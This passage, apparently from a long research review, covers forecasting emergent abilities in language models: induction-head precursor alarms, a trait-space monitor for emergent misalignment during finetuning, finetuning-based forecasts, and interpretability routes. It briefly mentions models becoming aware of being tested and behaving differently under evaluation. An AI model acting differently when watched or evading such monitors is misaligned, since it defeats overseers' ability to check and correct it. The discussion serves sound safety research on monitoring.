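| Remaining seeds | None | About 300 steps wide | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 300 steps wide | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | New language | 300 steps wide | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | New learning rate | 1,375 steps wide | 5 of 5 |

The proportional rule is less precise. At the original settings, where alarms typically came around step 5,500, its interval is almost as wide as the range of all 30 event times, so someone who had already trained a few models with those settings would learn little from it. The rule is useful when the settings have changed and there are no earlier runs to compare with, although five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of only 55%.

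Nobody knows why the alarm comes at about the 84% mark. Howe suggests that structures compete for the gradient, so that anything else worth learning delays induction and lengthens the gap proportionally. The proportion could well differ for other architectures or capabilities.

### Public models

Howe also examined five training runs from the Pythia family, with 70 to 410 million parameters, and found the same order of events. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, but the models gained almost nothing from repetition. At the next checkpoint, the gain was 9.7 nats. The precursor passed its threshold before the loss did in four of the five runs, even though Howe had again chosen the best loss threshold with hindsight.

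These runs can't show whether the alarm predicts differences between seeds. All five share a batch size and context length and made the jump at the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, so forecasting that checkpoint for every run would have been perfectly accurate.

Before examining two generations of OLMo models, Howe fixed the thresholds and predicted that the precursor would come first. Both generations confirmed this:

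| Model | Checkpoint with the precursor but without the ability | First checkpoint with the ability |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |

An earlier estimate, which put the transition in OLMo before its first public checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, was too early. The checkpoints are too far apart to measure a lead time, especially in OLMo-2. These results therefore support the order of events, but not the timing rule, in models that Howe did not design.

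An ability can also disappear. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training. A monitor that stops when the ability first appears would miss the decline.

### Independent evidence

Howe worked alone with one graphics card and studied a single capability. The models trained with many random seeds had two layers and learned artificial languages. No replication or published criticism seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

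Howe recorded each rule and prediction in a public code repository before running the test. This makes later changes visible, but it is weaker than registration with a third party, because an author could run a test privately before recording the plan. Howe also reports many failures, which makes selective reporting less likely. In four of them, the result met a condition Howe had set in advance for abandoning an idea.

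Other prospective tests have been less successful. The rule that Wang and colleagues applied to new runs flagged four of five that grokked, but also half of those that didn't. Verma used attention measurements, along with the training settings and weight norm, to predict after 1,000 epochs whether a network would generalise and keep that ability. Verma had decided beforehand to count the measurements as predictors only if they ranked runs correctly at least 85% of the time. On 50 new runs the figure was 79.9%, so Verma calls them "correlational only." The most informative input was the weight decay, which is known before training starts.

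The test closest to a safety application concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for this in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before the extra training, they found seven directions in each model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They found these by comparing activity under system prompts that called for a trait with activity under prompts that called for its opposite.

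During training, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction. A statistical model, fitted on four other datasets, converted the seven measurements into a predicted share of misaligned answers. The alarm sounded when the prediction exceeded 6%. The total amount of movement would not have been enough to predict this share, because two runs of the same model had moved about equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%.

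On three new datasets, the alarm sounded at or before the change in behaviour in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, and it stayed silent in all 12 benign ones. This is a good result, and the models were much larger than Howe's. But "at or before" also counts alarms at the checkpoint where the behaviour changed, which give no advance warning. Each run had only 13 checkpoints, ten steps apart, so an alarm could come at most about 120 steps before the change. With only 12 benign runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%.

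Nghiem and colleagues got the seven directions from the original model, so that step avoids the circularity problem. The problem remains in the conversion into a prediction, because fitting it required runs in which models had already become misaligned. They warn that a different architecture or training method may require new calibration. For example, when they updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the movement reached its full size within ten steps and no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed.

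### What the successful forecasts relied on

Olsson and colleagues had already analyzed the induction circuit in finished models in a 2022 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research website. Howe learned from this article to monitor the previous-token head, and that one-layer models could serve as negative controls.

The timing rule needed a different kind of prior knowledge. The figures of 975 steps and 1.19 come from runs in which induction heads had appeared. Howe's forecasts therefore rely on the ends of many similar runs, though not on the end of the run being forecast. They show that one can monitor a new run for a known capability. If no model had yet shown the capability, one would first have to guess the precursor, and there would be no measured delay to use.

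Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also have only one run at full scale, and no matching runs in which the capability cannot form. Howe thinks the most practical thing they could take from this research is a library of such runs, because they can leave out the relevant training data at any scale. They would still need to know which data the capability depends on.

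The most useful next test would be on a second capability, because it could show whether the 84% figure is specific to induction. Grammar in BERT is a natural candidate, since researchers already know that syntactic attention comes first. The BERT models trained with a penalty on that attention could serve as negative controls, but only as easy ones, because the penalty suppresses the precursor along with the ability. Harder controls would be models that form syntactic attention and still fail to learn the grammar.

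## Current forecasting practice and models whose mechanisms are unknown

Howe's method needs a known precursor to monitor. Developers of the largest models can predict loss well. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller training runs, to estimate a larger model's loss from its size, data and computing power. Research on predicting specific abilities is much less conclusive, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

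In November 2026, OpenAI described its own practice in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Its main measure of progress in pretraining is a single number, the log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token on text kept out of training. At present that text is OpenAI's own code. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert into the probability that a model typically gives to the right token:

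| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. It expects more "transformative capabilities" in the last row's range, but doesn't know what they will be and says it may not be testing for them. OpenAI is therefore forecasting that something important will happen, based on a few earlier levels that it matched to abilities afterwards.

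The essay lists several weaknesses of log-perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test data, so their figures aren't comparable. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, and close to it a small improvement could bring a large gain in ability. OpenAI nevertheless proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

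### Forecasting by fine-tuning smaller models

A forecast for one particular ability needs information about that ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get it by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a single task. A model that can only guess when prompted may do better than chance after fine-tuning, and the more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be. The method extrapolates this relationship back to ordinary prompting:

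1. Take checkpoints of a small model that still performs at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of them on different numbers of examples, D.
3. For each D, find the pretraining loss E at which accuracy starts to rise. The formula for accuracy is A · max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss. Accuracy stays at B until L falls below E, then rises along a straight line.
4. Fit the curve E = k · (log D)^α + C, and read off its value at the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

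Suppose accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 10,000 examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 100. With ten examples, about as many as fit in a prompt, it should start to rise at 1.8. A scaling law then gives the model size needed to reach a loss of 1.8.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked:

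| Benchmark | Content | Lead, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 |

A lead of 4.3 means the first model with the ability needed 4.3 times as much compute as the best model used for the forecast. The GSM8K figure slightly overstates the lead, because a forecast made with more checkpoints failed before later forecasts succeeded again.

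This evidence is retrospective, since the larger models already existed and Snell and colleagues compared versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks. All four abilities appeared, so the tests can't show how often the method predicts an ability that never appears. They also made one forecast in advance, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The method predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but they had no such model to test this on.

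Snell and colleagues say their leads fall far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for abilities that smaller models already had to some degree. They also suspect that fine-tuning will work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. Another drawback is that using the method for a hazardous ability requires collecting examples of the task and training models to do it.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid the extra training. They run a model over a solution written by an expert and take measurements at every token, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly when given the previous ones. They used scores on four benchmarks to learn a combination of 80 such measurements that ranks models,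 then tested it on two other benchmarks.

Across 18 reasoning models, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with actual performance, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.33 for an earlier method based on loss on expert reasoning. Patel and colleagues also predicted accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. Their approach is much better than tracking the loss, but someone has to specify the task and supply solutions. Patel and colleagues also cite a finding by Lourie and colleagues (2025) that only a minority of scaling laws for specific tasks extrapolate reliably.

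### Are sudden abilities artefacts of the metric?

If abilities only seem to appear suddenly, a better test score might be all the warning anyone needs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this case in 2023. They argued that many reported jumps come from scores that give no credit for partial success, such as requiring an answer to match the correct one exactly. Suppose the answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability:

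| Probability of getting each token right | Probability of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. With continuous scores, Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth improvement, though they allowed that some jumps could be genuine. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes this caveat and then reports sudden changes in several continuous measures.

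Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored checkpoints on multiple-choice exams by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. Both scores, like accuracy, started to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Snell and colleagues saw the same on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower loss.

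Schaeffer and colleagues also counted how many combinations of task, model family and score show a jump, and found few. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to their criterion, which requires the range of scores to be 100 times the median difference between one model and the next size up. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median difference is 10. The ratio is 8.5, so the 70-point jump between the last two models doesn't count.

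Another test is to compare models that differ only in their random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored small addition models by their largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously. The models still fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed Pythia models of five sizes through training, with ten seeds per size. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The jump came at quite different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never showed it. However, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would also look like a jump.

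Schaeffer and colleagues' artefact explanation is clearly right about some abilities and wrong about others. Barez and colleagues agree, and add that we don't yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism. Where the explanation is right, a continuous score on the task already works as a progress measure, so forecasters don't need to look inside the model. An internal measure is most useful where even the continuous score stays flat.

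### What an internal measure would add

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that we can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviours such as deception without understanding models' internal mechanisms. Other abilities can sometimes be predicted without that understanding. Snell and colleagues predicted when models would start solving mathematics problems, even though they didn't know how the models solve them. But their method needs a task with a clear score and examples to train on, and deception is hard to turn into such a task.

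An internal measure could also distinguish between runs that get the same forecast from other methods. A scaling law predicts the same date for every seed, but the dates varied widely across Baherwani and colleagues' seeds, and Howe could predict such differences for induction heads. Patel and colleagues cite evidence that models with nearly the same loss can have substantially different abilities, so forecasts based on loss alone would miss these differences.

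Snell and colleagues, who use fine-tuning to make forecasts, don't know whether it speeds up a change that would have happened later or brings out an ability the model already has. Only evidence from inside the model is likely to settle this question. If the model already has the ability, a developer who waits for ordinary prompting to reveal it is waiting too long.

Finally, behavioural tests may become less trustworthy. OpenAI expects that models at the next level of perplexity will be more aware of being tested and that current methods of checking their alignment will deteriorate further. Researchers using an internal measure would not have to take a model's answers at face value, although a model that behaves differently when tested may also have different internal activity.

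An internal measure still has to improve on the loss, fine-tuning and expert solutions, which take less work to use than a reverse-engineered circuit. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues described three ways they hoped to obtain such measures for large models. These have fared very differently since then.

### Understanding whole networks

The most ambitious route proposed was to understand large models well enough to use parts of their mechanisms as progress measures. For several years, the prospects got worse. Single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and many researchers explained this by *superposition*, the idea that a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. They turned to studying combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability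 Techniques* recounts that methods that had worked on artificially simple models then failed on real ones, and that different teams got different results from the same model.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread this evidence. A famous neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

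The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's estimates for the "neuron poles" of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron's activity can go. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. For the older GPT-2 XL, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023. Hindustan Times reported that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the figures are not comparable.

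In an IBTimes UK article about the dispute, Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability." He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent main meaning might do something else in combination with others. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

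Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what neurons respond to does not explain how they form a circuit. In modular addition, most neurons could be described simply by a single frequency, but Nanda still had to work out how the network combined them. Recursive generalisation would also complicate monitoring. If a neuron goes from "iy" to "do it yourself" during training, a label from one checkpoint may be wrong at the next, so researchers would have to relabel the neurons at each checkpoint. Modern AI tools may make this practical.

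### Would cheaper reverse-engineering remove the circularity?

Suppose an ability appears on day 50 of a 100-day training run, and the developer then reverse-engineers the circuit to build a progress measure. The measure is ready on day 92 if the reverse-engineering takes six weeks, and on day 51 if it takes a day. The faster result is much better for every later run, and for other developers who have not reached the ability yet, but it is still too late to warn of the ability's first appearance.

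Mechanistic analysis could do more if analysts applied it to every checkpoint instead of waiting for the ability to appear. In the original addition network, a partial circuit existed for thousands of epochs while the test loss stayed flat. Someone able to interpret the network at epoch 5,000 might have found that circuit without knowing how the run would end. A forecast based on it would not be circular, because the circuit had not yet produced the behaviour.

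For this to work, the circuit has to form well before the behaviour appears, as it did in modular addition but not noticeably with induction heads and in-context learning. An analyst would also have to recognise the circuit while it is incomplete and infer what it will do when finished. The coset neuron in S5 shows that there may be little to see beforehand. The analyst would also have to judge whether the circuit will finish forming at all, since networks trained on wrong labels formed most of the structure for addition but never learned to add. Faster tools help with the search, but judging whether a circuit will finish forming requires many comparison runs, including failed ones.

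### From small models to large ones

Induction heads are still the best example of the second route, in which researchers use small, fully understood models to guide the search in large ones. Olsson and colleagues worked out the circuit in small models, and Howe used it to predict the order of events in the public OLMo models, though not the exact timing.

Baherwani and colleagues add causal evidence in models of up to 410 million parameters. They compared the first checkpoint that could continue a repeated sequence with the one just before it. When they ran the earlier checkpoint with the later one's attention patterns in 16 selected heads, it recovered most of the difference in performance. The selected heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that copies, as research on small models suggests. But both heads' patterns changed between the same two checkpoints, which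 are too far apart to show whether the previous-token head changed first. The experiment also requires attention patterns from a model that already has the ability, so it helps explain the ability but does not forecast it.

Fine-tuning might extend this route to abilities that no model yet has without special training. If fine-tuning gives a small model such an ability early, researchers could reverse-engineer it there and look for the same components in the large model as it trains. Snell and colleagues did not try this, and it would fail if fine-tuned models solve the task differently from models that acquire the ability in pretraining. But if it worked, researchers would have a finished circuit to study before the large model forms one, and the circularity argument depends on the lack of such a circuit.

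### Measures that nobody has to understand

The remaining route is to use automated analysis that humans can't follow or measures that are the same for every task. It includes the task-agnostic measures tested on grokking and the local learning coefficient. So far, these measures have been better at detecting changes than at predicting them.

Developers rely on the loss as their task-independent measure. It changes smoothly and requires no knowledge of any mechanism. But Nanda and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it doesn't explain why sudden changes happen, and OpenAI's essay doesn't resolve that objection.

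Researchers can also use Patel and colleagues' learned combination of 80 measurements without understanding why it works, but it uses only the model's outputs. A similar combination of internal measurements would be easy to fit but also easy to fool. Howe found that a forecaster fitted on ordinary grokking runs lost most of its lead under interventions.

### Traits named in advance

Some internal monitors require a description of what to look for but not an understanding of the circuit. One example is Nghiem and colleagues' alarm for emergent misalignment, which tracks seven directions, each corresponding to a character trait. Such directions are known as *persona vectors*.

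Suppose a model has only two neurons, whose average activity is (4, 3) when a prompt asks for dishonest answers and (1, −1) when it asks for honest ones. The difference, (3, 4), gives the direction for dishonesty. If further training shifts the model's activity on ordinary prompts by (1, 2), the activity moves 2.2 units in that direction. A shift of (−2, 1.5) is slightly larger overall but doesn't move the activity in that direction at all.

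Barez and colleagues describe further research in which such features predicted whether a fine-tuned model would become misaligned, and signals available before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the model would be afterward.

This avoids much of the circularity problem because the model can portray a trait long before it adopts it. For example, a normally honest model can still write a liar's lines. The method doesn't work for an ability the model lacks, such as designing a working exploit, because no prompt can elicit it. Persona vectors are therefore better suited to warning of changes in what a model tends to do than in what it can do.

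They also depend on the trait being a single thing. Cammarata argues that "deception" is a useful starting point, but that the components behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that matters for alignment. Two models could move equally far along the same direction while different components cause the change. In practice, though, crude methods have done well so far. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to detect lies with detailed maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler techniques.

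### Three kinds of warning

How useful a warning is depends on what a developer can do about it, and that differs greatly between an alarm that something is changing, one that a named capability is forming, and one that an unnamed capability is forming:

| Warning | Current basis | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Something is changing | Loss, task-agnostic measures | Save more checkpoints, repeat all tests, restrict access to the model |
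| A named capability is forming | Fine-tuning, expert solutions, a known precursor | Run specific tests, prepare safeguards, change the training data |
| An unnamed capability is forming | Nothing that works in advance | Find out what the new structure does |

A general alarm is useful if responding to it takes few resources. A developer could save an extra checkpoint at every false alarm, since the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. But something is always changing in a large model, so an alarm that goes off for better punctuation as well as for a dangerous ability would not justify halting the run very often. OpenAI's proposed limits avoid this problem by fixing the stopping point beforehand, regardless of what the model can do at that point.

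A developer can act more precisely when a forecast names the capability. If the forecast concerns finding security flaws, there is time to fix the most exposed software or limit who can use the model. Developers can sometimes prevent the capability altogether. Barez and colleagues describe the Deep Ignorance project, which removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and adding it later by fine-tuning was hard. Models like these could also serve as negative controls for an internal alarm, at a much more realistic scale than Howe's two-layer networks.

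Nobody can yet give advance warning of a capability that no one has named. Grouping training examples by how their loss changes can reveal a skill that no one was looking for, but only after the model has begun to learn it. A complete inventory of neurons, if Cammarata's approach leads to one, might show new concepts appearing between checkpoints. But it could easily miss an ability that combines neurons the model already had, and Nanda doubts completeness because of this possibility. Realistically, researchers would use such a signal to decide where to look, so that they can work out what the model is learning and write a test for it before training goes much further.
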